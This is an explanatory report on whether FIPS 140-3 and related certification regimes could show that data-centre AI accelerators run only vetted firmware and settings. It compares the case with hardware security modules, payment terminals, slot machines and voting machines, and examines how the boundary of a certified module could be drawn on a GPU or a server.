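# Certifying AI accelerator firmware and configuration against approved-mode security standards

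## What has to be proved, and the parts of an accelerator involved

AI accelerators are chips or cards designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kind are the graphics processing units (GPUs) in large data centres. Every accelerator has firmware, which is low-level software that runs on the device's internal processors and controls the hardware. The programs and models that a user runs on the device are called the workload. Whoever controls the firmware can change what the device does and, if the device is badly designed, what it reports about itself.

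FIPS 140, a US federal standard for products that perform cryptography, is one of the longest-running government schemes for certifying security products. It was first issued in 1994, and the current version is FIPS 140-3. A laboratory tests the product, a government body reviews the results, and a public certificate identifies the version that passed. The tested protections hold only in the "approved mode" described in the product's rules of use. Customers, regulators and would-be treaty inspectors have reason to ask whether this kind of certification could show that accelerators already in use in data centres run only vetted software.

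Suppose one of them visits a data centre. Call this party the verifier. The owner, who possesses and operates the machines, hands over a FIPS 140-3 certificate and opens the door to a hall of 500 servers with eight GPUs in each. Do these 4,000 GPUs run only vetted software? The certificate can't settle that alone, because the question bundles together five claims:

1. Someone competent reviewed a particular firmware image, meaning the exact file that loads into the device.
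2. The device will run only reviewed images.
3. The device's settings stay locked in the state that the reviewers examined.
4. Claims 2 and 3 hold on this device now.
5. Someone has vetted the workloads on top as well.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A laboratory may have reviewed one firmware image while the device accepts a dozen others, or the device may run the reviewed image with the wrong settings. NVIDIA's H100 GPU, for instance, has a confidential-computing mode, which stops the server's operator from reading or changing protected data on the GPU. NVIDIA also provides a developer version of that mode, which follows the same workflow with the security protections off, so that programmers can trace performance problems. Checking the firmware version alone would not show which of the two modes is in use.

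The biggest difference between accelerators and the products that FIPS 140 usually covers concerns Claim 5. A hardware security module stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request. Its firmware is more or less the whole application, so there is hardly any other workload to vet. By contrast, a GPU is designed to run whatever program its user supplies.

### Where the software sits

This section uses NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs as its example because outsiders have studied them closely, although most of the relevant firmware is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) infers what the H100's internal processors do by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing it with the company's patents. Together with the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* and *VBIOS* pages, the paper gives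 a workable description of the GPU itself. The last few items come from the rest of the server.

- The boot ROM holds the first code to run after power-on, which the manufacturer fixes in the chip and nobody can change later.
- The security processor, which NVIDIA calls the Foundation Security Processor or FSP, checks other firmware before letting it run.
- The management processor on the chip, the GPU System Processor or GSP, initialises the GPU and manages its resources.
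- The card firmware, or VBIOS, sits in memory on the card and helps to start several of the chip's small processors before the driver loads.
- The driver runs on the server's main processor and passes programs, data and commands to the GPU.
- The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer through which administrators monitor, update and restart the server remotely.
- Switches carry data between GPUs, and between GPUs and the rest of the server.
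- Network cards connect the server to other servers and to storage.

NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, from August 2026, lists 21 components that have their own firmware versions. The VBIOS is one of them, and others include the power supplies and disk drives. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists 26, although some appear to be alternative makes of the same drive. In larger systems, the switches are almost servers themselves, and NVIDIA supplies separate update files for the BMC and the BIOS (start-up firmware) of its NVLink switches.

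The B300 list does not include firmware for the GSP, the GPU's own management processor. According to Gu and colleagues, that firmware typically comes bundled with the driver, which loads it into the GPU at start-up. So a verifier could match all 21 versions against an approved list and still not know what the GSP was running, unless the check also covered the driver.

The BMC matters because it can be used to change the components that do AI computation, although it does none itself. In NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*, the administrator sends a single command, with a username and password, to the BMC's network address, and this updates the VBIOS, the GPU switches and several other parts together. BMC commands can also turn the H100's confidential-computing mode on or off.

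Settings are separate from the firmware. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, the FSP exposes configuration values that software can change without a firmware update, including those for memory error correction, confidential-computing mode and the links between GPUs. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each setting has an active value, in force since the last start, and a persistent value that the card stores for later starts. A verifier who reads only the active value cannot tell how the GPU will be configured after the next restart.

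### How a device checks its own firmware

The few techniques that provide evidence for claims 2, 3 and 4 all begin with a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-384, for example, produces 384 bits whether the file is 225 kilobytes or 65 megabytes. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to build a second file with the same hash. Comparing two large firmware images therefore only requires comparing their hashes.

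The manufacturer creates a digital signature from the image's hash using a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. When a Hopper or Blackwell GPU (two recent NVIDIA generations) starts, the driver gives the FSP the location of the first piece of GSP firmware, along with its SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature. The FSP checks the signature before that firmware runs. A valid signature shows that the key's holder approved this exact file, but not that anyone reviewed it.

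Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage runs the next only if the next stage's signature is valid. On those same GPUs, the FSP checks the first piece of GSP firmware, which then checks and launches the main GSP firmware. Secure boot is the usual evidence for claim 2, but I think it is easy to read too much into it.

Secure boot accepts any firmware the manufacturer signed, but claim 2 is about firmware that passed review. These are the same only if the manufacturer signs only reviewed firmware and the device rejects older signed images with known flaws. NVIDIA lists firmware revocation as a feature of its earlier Turing and Ampere generations. Revocation helps block the older images but doesn't stop the manufacturer from signing unreviewed ones.

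In measured boot, each stage hashes the next and records the hash where later software cannot alter it. If a GPU starts with an outdated but properly signed VBIOS, secure boot may allow it, but measured boot will record the old image's hash, so someone checking the record can find it.

The first link in any such chain is the root of trust, the hardware and fixed code that the device relies on first and that nothing else checks. In a Hopper GPU, it is the FSP with its boot ROM. The Linux kernel documentation explains that the code has to be in read-only memory, because an attacker who could rewrite it could make it approve anything. Product lists use the term more loosely. The B300 guide has three entries for an "ERoT" (external root of trust), a separate controller that checks firmware from outside the chip it protects. All three have version numbers, and the guide gives update times for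 them, so part of what is called a root of trust can change, and a reviewer has to find out which part.

Attestation sends the record to someone outside the machine. The device signs its measurements, and the verifier compares them with reference values, which are the published hashes of accepted firmware and settings. A customer who rents an H100 might request a report from it, confirm that the signature traces back to a key that NVIDIA burned into that chip, and refuse to load a model if the VBIOS hash is not on the accepted list. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, extends this process to a whole server. The platform finds out which devices are present, collects measurements from each, checks their certificates and signatures, and then accepts each device or decides on a remedy. The first step is important because the platform cannot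 detect a problem through attestation in a device it never queries.

### FIPS 140-3, Common Criteria and SP 800-193

FIPS 140-3 is a standard for certifying cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware, firmware or software that does cryptographic work inside a stated boundary, and the certificate covers only what is inside that boundary. A 2019 Federal Register notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains that FIPS 140-3 adopts the requirements of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012, which defines four security levels across 11 areas. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* describes how accredited independent laboratories test modules and how the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), run jointly by the US and Canadian governments, reviews the results and issues validations. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they require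 cryptographic protection, and NIST regards data encrypted with unvalidated cryptography as unprotected plaintext.

On 28 November 2026 NIST listed 226 modules under test. The 225 it named include encrypted drives, hardware security modules, routers, operating-system libraries and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's iLO server management controllers. None of the named modules is a data-centre GPU, though the list leaves out modules that have already been certified.

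Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products in general. National bodies run the schemes, and licensed laboratories do the evaluations. A product receives a certificate if it meets a particular set of requirements, often a "protection profile" for its product type. Certification is not universally required, but some governments require it for certain purchases, as the United States does for many commercial security products in national security systems. A certificate covers only what the profile covers, but that scope can be closer to the verifier's problem than the scope of FIPS 140-3. For example, a draft Common Criteria profile for general-purpose computing platforms (2020) included GPUs, management controllers, network cards and boot firmware as parts of the platform.

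NIST's Special Publication 800-193 describes mechanisms for protecting a platform's firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur, and recovering from them. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) names system manufacturers and component suppliers as the main audience, and *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) adds that administrators and users can use it when deciding what to buy. Of the three documents, it bears most directly on claim 2, but it is only guidance. NIST issues no certificate for following it, so a manufacturer's statement that a product does so carries no government validation.

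### Certifying a design and inspecting a device

Without touching a machine, the verifier can check the CMVP's public database to see whether the validation is active, and can read the boundary, versions and rules of use in the security policy, a public document that accompanies the certificate. If the boundary encloses only one component of the GPU, the GPU itself is not validated, because a product cannot claim validation just for containing a validated module. NIST also gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly.

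All of this concerns a design. NIST's *Validated Modules* tells buyers to compare the version, part number or release on the certificate with what the vendor is offering. It also warns that the standard has no supply-chain requirements, so the CMVP does not assess the supplier's reliability or ownership. Vendors may put several hardware models on one certificate, some fully tested and some only partially, and the rules in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* don't require the security policy to say which are which.

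When a vendor patches a module, the original version keeps its validation, but the new version has none until a laboratory tests it and the CMVP accepts the update. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) still strongly recommends patching, followed by an expedited validation. An owner who follows that advice will sometimes run firmware that the certificate does not name. This situation is ordinary. The August 2026 release for the DGX B300, for example, included security fixes for the GPU tray.

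Settings raise the same difficulty. Many certificates carry the caveat "When operated in approved mode", which NIST explains means that the module can also run in a non-approved mode. A verifier can learn from the caveat that a compliant state exists, but not whether a given GPU is in that state today.

Inspection starts instead with the installed unit. A NIST guide on supply-chain security describes how manufacturers can create verifiable descriptions of a device and its components, and how a buyer can check the device against them at delivery and again later in its life. A certified version can serve as the benchmark for these checks. If the 500 servers in the hall are DGX B300s, with 21 listed components in each, the verifier has at least 10,500 firmware versions to check, not counting drivers, settings or repeated parts, and the next update will change some of them.

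## How single-purpose devices are certified and kept in an approved mode

FIPS 140-3 suits hardware security modules (HSMs) unusually well, so they show how the scheme works under favourable conditions. Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys inside HSMs, which sign or encrypt data for other programs without revealing the keys.

The nShield 5s, for example, is a card that plugs into a server's PCI Express slot, as many GPUs do, but it has one modest processor and three pieces of firmware: the main image, a recovery image and a bootloader. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026), which gives the card's public rules of use, sets the cryptographic boundary at the heat sink and the outer edge of the epoxy that covers the circuit board. The certificate excludes no component inside that boundary.

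### What approved mode restricts

FIPS 140-3 treats a module as a set of services, which are operations someone can request, such as encrypting a file or reporting a version number. The underlying international standard, ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012), defines approved mode as a set of services in which at least one uses an approved security function, such as an encryption algorithm on the permitted list. The set may also include services unrelated to security, but it excludes non-approved security functions.

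A module in approved mode won't encrypt data with an obsolete cipher. On the nShield 5s, approved mode also blocks the import or export of secret or private keys in readable form. The rule about algorithms has exceptions, such as the Brainpool family of elliptic curves, which Entrust lists as "non-approved, allowed".

The "approved" in "approved mode" describes the cryptography. The definition does not limit a device to approved software, although people often read it that way. For example, reading the nShield's clock is an approved service. The newer edition of the standard, ISO/IEC (2025), gives a compression service that includes encryption as an example of an approved process, and the compression algorithm itself needs no approval. For the same reason, an accelerator's matrix multiplications would need no approval, whichever model they belonged to.

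HSMs themselves provide a counterexample. An nShield customer can write a program, sign it, and have the card run it in a container that Entrust calls a SEE machine. The card checks the program's signature before creating the container and again before starting it. Creating, starting and stopping these containers are all approved services. The security policy identifies the firmware that the laboratory tested, but not any customer's program.

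Thales' Luna HSMs have a similar feature called Functionality Modules, which add algorithms or other functions to the firmware. According to Thales' *FIPS Compliance*, firmware up to version 7.4.2 did not allow them in approved mode. Later versions do, but customers are responsible for making sure that their additions comply.

A module can also have non-approved services, which it offers only outside approved mode. During the drafting of FIPS 140-3, one commenter proposed that validated modules run only in approved mode. The proposal failed because vendors would be reluctant to build separate products for the US government, which would leave the government with fewer modules at higher prices. So the buyer is mostly responsible for putting the device into approved mode and keeping it there.

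### How a service signals that it is approved

Every service must give the user a status indicator showing when it is using approved cryptography in an approved way. The testing laboratory atsec (2019) lists this among the requirements that apply at all four security levels. The indicator is most useful on a module that offers both approved and non-approved services, because a program that requests a signature can check whether the result counts as approved.

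The nShield 5s has no non-approved services in its certified configuration, so a return code of 0 or "OK" in approved mode is enough to show that an approved service succeeded.

The approved-service indicator covers a single request. It doesn't identify the firmware version that handled the request or record what else the device was doing. Even if every indicator from a GPU showed an approved service, a verifier would learn that the GPU's encryption met the standard but nothing about the model it was training.

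### Self-tests and the firmware load test

An nShield 5s checks itself in stages when it starts. It verifies a digital signature on the bootloader, another on the main firmware and a third on a separate library partition. It also runs known-answer tests, in which each algorithm processes a fixed input and the card compares the output with a stored correct answer. If a test fails, the card enters an error state and someone has to reboot it.

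The card repeats most of its known-answer tests every 24 hours, but it repeats the firmware integrity tests only when someone reboots it. A card that has run for a year without a restart therefore last checked its stored firmware a year ago, even though it tested its AES encryption within the past day. This design is reasonable for an HSM, where the main worry is a fault that silently weakens the cryptography, though it is less reassuring to someone worried mainly about altered firmware.

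The firmware load test covers updates. The officer in charge sends the card an update file. A separate command makes the card verify the file's signature and, if it is valid, write the new firmware to flash memory. The officer can also make the card refuse older releases by setting a minimum "VSN", a number attached to each firmware release.

NIST is still adjusting the certification rules. Its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* records four changes in 2025 and 2026 to the guidance on firmware loading alone. The April 2026 change clarified that an update may replace all of a module's firmware without counting as "complete image replacement", which the guidance treats separately.

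Like secure boot, the load test accepts any firmware the vendor signed, whether or not it has been validated. Thales tells its customers that it does not submit every Luna release to NIST because validation can take a long time. It also says that any Luna firmware version can operate in FIPS mode, but only the validated versions comply with the standard. The owner therefore has to choose a validated version.

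### Roles, passwords and erasing keys

The standard divides the people and programs that use a module into roles. The most important is the crypto officer, who sets the module up and manages it. The nShield 5s has two officer roles and one for ordinary users:

- The Platform Crypto Officer handles firmware updates, logs, the clock and factory resets, and logs in with a cryptographic key over SSH, a standard protocol for secure remote access.
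- The nShield Security Officer controls the card's long-term keys and security permissions, and logs in with smartcards.
- The User Client, usually an application, asks the card to generate keys, sign data and so on, and also logs in over SSH.

Entrust puts the chance of guessing the login key at 2⁻¹²⁸ for one random attempt. The card can process about 2²⁰ commands a minute, so an attacker's chance of success in that time would be 2⁻¹⁰⁸, below the limit of one in 100,000. Anyone can reboot the card or discover its network address without logging in, but almost everything else requires a role.

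These controls work well against thieves and junior staff who exceed their authority, but they do little against the owner, because the owner appoints the officers.

The officer can also zeroise the module, which destroys its keys and other secrets so that nobody can recover them. On the nShield 5s, a factory reset overwrites them with zeros. Zeroisation is useful when a company retires an HSM or suspects an attack, and it is also the main mechanism that keeps the device in its approved mode.

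### What Levels 1 to 4 add

The approved algorithms are the same at every level, but the levels differ in how hard the module makes it to reach the keys by other means, as the table drawn from atsec shows.

| Area | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Production-grade components | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | Strong enclosure or coating; detection and response if someone opens a cover or door; protection from probing | Detection and response around the whole module; measures against deliberately induced faults |
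| Temperature and voltage | No requirement | No requirement | Built-in protection, or testing, against abnormal conditions | Built-in protection |
| Operators | Separate roles | Login by role or by individual | Login by individual | Login by individual with more than one factor |
| Firmware integrity | Any approved technique | Digital signature or keyed code | Digital signature | Digital signature |
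| Manually established keys | May enter or leave in readable form | May enter or leave in readable form | Encrypted, split between people, or sent over a trusted channel | Same as Level 3 |
| Vendor's testing | Functional | Functional | Low-level | Low-level |

Physical protection separates the levels most clearly. A Level 1 module can be an ordinary circuit board. At Level 2, an attacker can still get in but should leave marks. From Level 3 up, the module must resist or respond to an attack, for instance by destroying its keys when someone opens the cover. ISO/IEC intended the levels to cover locations ranging from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected site.

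The nShield 5s meets Level 3 with hard, opaque epoxy over its circuitry. It also shuts down if its temperature falls to 2°C or reaches 95°C, or if its supply voltage goes outside the range of 8 to 14.5 volts, because attackers can use extreme conditions to make a chip malfunction. Entrust ships the card by ordinary carrier and tells customers to inspect the epoxy when the card arrives and every month afterwards. FIPS 140-3 does not provide inspectors, so these checks depend on the customer.

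Even a module certified at a high level may not be secure in every respect. ISO/IEC warns that compliance alone does not ensure that a particular module is secure. The nShield 5s is Level 3 overall, but its policy lists "not applicable" for protection against non-invasive attacks, such as measuring the card's power consumption.

### Putting an nShield 5s into approved mode

An officer who takes a new card out of its box has to establish that it is the certified product and then configure it. Entrust gives instructions for both, which come down to six steps:

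1. Inspect the card and its epoxy for damage.
2. Run `hsmadmin status` and compare the three firmware versions with the policy. The main firmware should be 13.4.5-751-56c6f1db, for example, and the policy accepts either of two bootloader versions.
3. Run `enquiry` and check the product name, hardware part number and revision.
4. Initialise the card with `hsmadmin enroll`.
5. Create a "Security World", Entrust's name for a set of keys and the rules that govern them, with the mode set to `fips-140-level-3`.
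6. Run `enquiry` again and look for three active modes, one of which is `FIPSLevel3Enforcedv2`.

The comparison covers three firmware versions, three hardware details and three modes. After that, nobody can switch the card to a non-compliant mode without first erasing its unprotected secrets.

The procedure works because the officer is checking their own device. An outside inspector who watches the officer type `enquiry` sees text on the owner's screen, and the owner could have replaced the program that prints it. The nShield 5s has a service better suited to an outside inspector, called "Sign module state", which returns a signed certificate describing the card's current configuration. The inspector would still have to confirm that the signing key belonged to a genuine card. The instructions for checking approved mode do not use this service.

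The ISO/IEC standard is moving towards meeting outsiders' needs. It now defines attestation, with a record that can include firmware hashes and details of settings. The 2012 edition, which FIPS 140-3 adopted, does not define the term.

### Why changing one setting erases a Luna HSM

Thales uses a single setting, HSM policy 12 ("Allow non-FIPS algorithms"), to put a Luna HSM into approved mode. When the policy is set to 0 rather than 1, the HSM blocks every algorithm that FIPS does not permit. The security officer can set it by hand after initialising the device or apply it through a template during initialisation. Thales recommends the template for auditing because it ensures that the HSM has been in FIPS mode throughout its use.

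Changing policy 12 in either direction wipes the entire HSM and destroys all its partitions, the separate areas that hold different applications' keys. Thales explains that this stops keys from crossing between the approved and non-approved environments. Without the wipe, a key that a Luna generated with an outdated method outside FIPS mode could survive the switch to FIPS mode. The device would then be "approved" while relying on a key that approved mode would never have created. After a switch in the other direction, a key that an auditor believed was safe could be used with a weak algorithm.

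The erasure makes a policy change very hard to hide. If a bank administrator changes policy 12, every application that depends on that HSM loses its keys. Someone would have to restore them from backups, if suitable backups exist, and explain the outage. The setting does not stop a determined owner from leaving FIPS mode, but it makes a quick switch out and back disruptive.

To check the mode, an administrator logs in and runs `hsm showinfo`, which prints a line stating that the HSM is in FIPS approved operation mode. The same line appears on unvalidated firmware, so an auditor must also compare the firmware version with Thales's list. The auditor can't rely on the line to identify the standard either. Thales's *FIPS Compliance* for the Luna USB HSM 7 gives the example "FIPS 140-2 approved operation mode", although that product has a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

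Since firmware 7.7.1, an owner can leave policy 12 at 1 and put individual partitions into FIPS mode, so even a device this simple can have some partitions in approved mode and others not. An auditor who relied on the HSM-wide setting would wrongly conclude that a compliant partition was not in approved mode. Later allowing non-FIPS algorithms in a FIPS-mode partition destroys its contents, but according to Thales, the reverse change does not.

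### Payment terminals

NIST does not visit HSM owners, and it usually has no reason to, since a bank that weakens its own HSM mainly harms itself. Regulators of payment terminals, slot machines and voting machines have a harder problem, because somebody with access to the machine may profit from changing its software.

The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body founded by the major card networks, sets the rules for payment terminals. Its PIN Transaction Security standard (PCI PTS) covers the terminals on which customers type their PINs. A recognised laboratory tests each model, and the council publishes a list of approved models with their hardware and firmware versions.

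The PCI list of approved payment terminals gives firmware version numbers, but there is no published hash for an inspector to compare. Instead, the terminal checks its own firmware, and the manufacturer controls the signing key. PCI PTS requires the terminal to test the firmware's integrity and authenticity at start-up and at least once a day, and to fail securely if the test fails. The terminal must also make its secret keys unusable if it detects tampering.

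A separate standard, PCI DSS, requires merchants to keep a list of their terminals and inspect them for tampering or substitution at intervals based on the merchant's own risk analysis. Shop staff do the physical inspection. They might compare a terminal's serial number with the list and look for broken seals or unfamiliar cables, but they aren't expected to examine the firmware.

A 2012 breach at Barnes & Noble, a US bookseller, shows how this can fail. Criminals tampered with one PIN pad in each of 63 shops, and the devices stayed in use, capturing customers' card details and PINs. The company disconnected the PIN pads in all of its nearly 700 shops. It did not publish enough technical detail to show whether the criminals had altered firmware or added hardware.

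### Slot machines

Gambling regulators' inspections come closest to what an AI verifier would want. Many of these regulators use GLI-11, a technical standard for casino gaming machines published by the testing company Gaming Laboratories International. Nevada has its own technical standards and approves machines through its Gaming Control Board.

GLI-11 requires a modern machine to use a hash of at least 128 bits to detect unauthorised or corrupted software, and to refuse to run it. An inspector must also be able to authenticate the control program, the software that determines how the game behaves, without relying on the machine's own check, either by using outside equipment or by removing the storage and reading it elsewhere.

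The regulator or its testing laboratory records reference hashes when it approves the program and keeps them. The regulator's agents can open a machine on the casino floor and compare its hashes with the reference hashes. GLI-11 lets each regulator decide when to check. In Nevada, agents can arrive unannounced, and a large jackpot often prompts a check of the machine before the casino pays.

The best-known failure came from inside the regulator. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a computer specialist at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, used his access to alter the software in slot machines so that they would pay out after a player inserted coins in a particular sequence, and accomplices then played the machines. The scheme was exposed after an accomplice aroused suspicion by winning $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City in 1995. The weak point was the regulator's decision to trust one person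 with both the machines and the means of checking them, rather than the hash comparison itself.

### Voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission runs a voluntary certification programme for voting systems, and many states require its certificate or rely on its testing. The programme addresses how to connect the source code that reviewers read to the program that the machine runs, a problem that FIPS 140-3 largely leaves to the vendor.

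In a "trusted build", the manufacturer gives the source code to an accredited laboratory. The laboratory prepares a clean computer, checks the source files and compiler against recorded hashes, compiles the program under controlled conditions, and hashes the result. The manufacturer distributes software from this build, so the hash refers to code that came from the reviewed source, not merely to a file that the manufacturer supplied.

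The laboratory and the commission keep records of the build, and the manufacturer must provide tools for checking that an installed system matches the certified one. State and county officials do the checking, but federal certification sets no timetable for it, so practice varies. Some jurisdictions compare hashes when they accept new equipment and again before or after an election, while others rely much more on seals, locked rooms and test ballots.

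In 2003, a California state audit found that Diebold, a large manufacturer of voting machines, had installed software without state certification in all 17 counties that used its equipment. In three of them, the software also lacked federal approval. The state banned one of Diebold's touchscreen models the next year. The current federal programme did not exist yet, but its trusted builds would not have prevented this on their own. The counties had certified versions to compare their machines against, and the discrepancy remained until the state made the comparison.

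### What makes these regimes work

Certification of HSMs, payment terminals, slot machines and voting machines relies on much the same six conditions, but few of the regimes meet all six.

- The device has a fixed function. A reviewer of a slot machine's control program knows what the machine is supposed to do and can look for departures from it. Customer programs on HSMs already weaken this condition, and general programmability removes most of it for accelerators.
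- It offers few services. The nShield 5s has under a hundred, each with a stated role and purpose, so a laboratory can go through all of them. Accelerators have many more ways in, including management functions that can change firmware and settings.
- Updates are rare enough for review to keep up. Thales can tell its customers to stay on a short list of validated Luna versions. That advice becomes harder to follow if every few months bring urgent security fixes, each of which needs revalidation.
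- The boundary is small. Three firmware versions describe an nShield 5s, whereas the list for one DGX B300 server has 21.
- An inspector can reach the machine and use equipment that the owner does not control. This is the main advantage of the gambling regime over the FIPS one, where the owner usually runs the check. Harris's case is a reason to use more than one inspector.
- Changing the mode or the software costs the owner something. A Luna loses its keys, and a casino that runs altered software risks its licence. Erasing an accelerator's memory would be a much weaker deterrent, since the owner could load another copy of the model and carry on.

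## Choosing which part of the accelerator to certify

A company applying for a FIPS 140-3 certificate must first define the boundary of the module to be certified, because almost every later requirement depends on it. According to atsec's summary of the standard, the applicant must describe all the hardware, software and firmware in the module, and specify every interface and every path that data takes in or out. For an HSM, that means one card and a few connectors. For AI hardware, the boundary could enclose a small block of circuitry inside one GPU, or a whole server. One reference configuration in NVIDIA's *List of NVIDIA-Certified Systems* has two main processors, eight GPUs and nine network adaptors. The certification in that title is NVIDIA's own and is separate from FIPS.

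Applicants usually want a small module, because it costs less to document and test and fewer updates affect it, while verifiers want the boundary to include everything that could change what the GPU does. FIPS 140-3 leaves the choice largely to the applicant, so a verifier should check the boundary before the security level or the list of algorithms. For example, a Level 3 certificate that covers only a random-number generator is not much help to a verifier who wants to know what the GPU's management processor is running.

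### A security block inside the chip

NIST's implementation guidance, which tells laboratories how to interpret the standard, allows a module to be only part of a chip, called a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem. The module's boundary is the edge of that part, so its ports are connections inside the chip. Nobody can put a tamper-evident cover on one region of silicon, so the physical tests apply to the chip's package. The rest of the chip shares that package but isn't covered by the other tests.

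The validation covers the block only in the chip where the laboratory tested it. A manufacturer that reuses the design in a new chip needs a new validation, even if the block hasn't changed. Micron, for example, has four certificates on NIST's list of active validations, one for the "sub chip security subsystem" in each of four controllers.

Google has divided its hardware further. It has separate certificates for an inline encryption engine, an engine that encrypts and compresses data on request, a random-number generator and a block that protects data on its way to storage. Intel is seeking validation for blocks with the same names. On 30 November 2026, NIST (2026) listed four of Intel's submissions as awaiting resubmission, and others were still at laboratories. The shared names probably come from a processor for networking and storage that the two companies designed together. None of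 these certificates names that processor as a whole.

NVIDIA also has a narrow module, for the Vera PSC. Vera is its server CPU, designed to work alongside its GPUs, and PSC stands for Platform Security Controller, which NVIDIA describes as an embedded security engine. The sec-certs tracking page *NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module* first recorded the module in the government's queue on 21 August 2026 and under review from 16 September. NIST validated it on 23 November as certificate 5600, so it was no longer in NIST's displayed queue on 30 November. Judging by the name, the certificate covers only the CPU's security engine, so it is not evidence about the firmware in the accompanying GPUs.

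A small block is a good candidate for certification because it has a fixed job and few interfaces, and its firmware may change rarely. It therefore meets most of the conditions that make HSM certification work. The manufacturer can also keep the rest of the chip's design confidential.

Certifying only one block leaves the firmware that block accepts outside the certificate. If NVIDIA certified only the FSP, the security processor on a Hopper GPU, a laboratory would test the FSP's signature check. The driver supplies the GSP firmware at every start, according to the Linux kernel documentation, so that firmware would be an input to the module, much like a document submitted to an HSM for signing. If NVIDIA later signed a faulty GSP image, the FSP would accept it and the certificate would still be valid.

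### The whole chip or the whole card

A boundary around the chip includes the processors that the FSP starts. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* describes the H100's chain of trust as an external root of trust, if the system has one, followed by the FSP, the GSP and a security processor called SEC2. The last three are microcontrollers on the chip. The reply assigns the root of trust for measurement to the external controller, so a chip boundary could exclude the component that starts the measurements a verifier checks.

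A boundary around the card would also include the memory that holds the VBIOS, and the external controller if the manufacturer mounts it on the card. The H100 comes as a plug-in card and as a module that attaches to a board shared with other GPUs, so the security policy has to list part numbers for each version the certificate covers.

The card is a practical unit to certify because buyers order cards, and an inspector can count them and read their labels. In the hall with 500 servers, the certificate would apply to 4,000 cards. In September 2025, NIST also added guidance on reusing evidence from physical-security tests, which may make it cheaper to certify several similar cards.

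The card doesn't store all its firmware. The GSP image, which usually comes with the driver, runs inside the boundary, but its stored copy is outside. The applicant can name a particular GSP image as part of the module, which is what a verifier would want, but if a driver update then brings a new image, the GPU no longer runs the certified version. Applicants have good reason to avoid this, and might ask for an exclusion.

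### Excluded components

ISO/IEC's 2012 standard lets an applicant exclude hardware, software or firmware inside the boundary from the standard's requirements after showing that it cannot interfere with the module's approved secure operation. The security policy must identify any excluded components. Exclusion is sensible for something like a status light, and it saves the laboratory from testing parts unrelated to security.

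On a GPU, exclusions could cover most of the chip. An applicant might argue that the compute cores, which do the matrix arithmetic, never handle the keys that protect the link to the driver, and that no fault in them could weaken the encryption. The argument might be correct, but it would do little to reassure a verifier, who cares more about the compute cores than the encryption.

A less obvious example is a power-management processor that controls the chip's clock speed. It might have no access to any key, so it could plausibly be excluded. Altered firmware on that processor could still slow the GPU down or misreport how hard the GPU was working. Excluding a component requires a sound argument that it can't harm the cryptography, but that argument may be irrelevant to whether the component can deceive an inspector.

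The GSP firmware would be much harder to exclude if it helped set up protected sessions or controlled the processors that did. An applicant would have to show that the GPU's main management software could not interfere with the GPU's security functions, and a laboratory should be sceptical of that claim.

### Operational environments

FIPS 140-3 also classifies the environment in which a module's code runs, according to how far anyone can change it:

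- A non-modifiable environment prevents changes to the module, its platform and its operating system. A block that runs only code from boot ROM could qualify.
- A limited environment allows controlled changes, such as firmware updates that pass the load test. An HSM that accepts only signed updates fits this description.
- A modifiable environment lets an operator add, remove or change functions, as on an ordinary Linux server. Here the standard adds requirements for the operating system, and a software module cannot be certified above Level 2.

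GPUs fit this scheme awkwardly because they are designed to run new software. Under the standard, an operating system is modifiable if someone can load and run software that the validation did not include.

The applicant's best answer is to show that customers' programs are separate from the firmware. The programs run on the compute cores, the firmware runs on its own small processors, and the hardware stops the programs from writing to the firmware's memory. If the laboratory accepts this, the firmware may count as running in a limited environment even though the GPU remains fully programmable. The nShield 5s, which has a certificate and runs customers' programs in containers, is a loose precedent.

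In a security policy, "limited" means that the module restricts changes to its own code. The word is easy to misread, because a GPU with a limited operational environment could still train any model that fits in its memory.

### The whole server

A FIPS 140-3 module can be as large as a server. NIST's list includes complete appliances, such as firewalls from Palo Alto Networks and Fortanix's DSM Appliance, which manages encryption keys. Each of these appliances does one job in a configuration that the vendor controls, whereas an AI server does many jobs and its owner may install a different operating system, network card or disk drive.

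A server boundary has the advantage of including the BMC, the system BIOS, the switches and the network adaptors. Some of these can change a GPU's firmware or settings from outside the card, so a verifier has good reason to want them covered.

Updates are the main argument against certifying the whole server. Version 26.07.2 of NVIDIA's firmware for the DGX H100 and H200 fixed a minor memory leak in the BMC and updated the system BIOS's secure boot keys, but contained no fixes for the GPU tray. If the certificate covered only the GPU cards, an owner could install the BMC and BIOS updates without changing any certified firmware. If it covered the server, fixing the minor leak would move all 500 machines to an unvalidated version. Even single-purpose appliances need frequent testing. NIST validated Fortanix's appliance on 19 October 2026, and by 27 November NIST's list of modules under test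 showed a Fortanix DSM Appliance at a laboratory again.

An owner could instead collect certificates for separate parts of the server. NIST has validated modules in HPE's iLO 5 and iLO 6 management controllers, AMD's "Genoa" and "Turin" server processors, an Amazon network and storage card, and many disk drives. Collecting these certificates is much more realistic than certifying the entire server, and each part a laboratory has tested is one less for the verifier to worry about.

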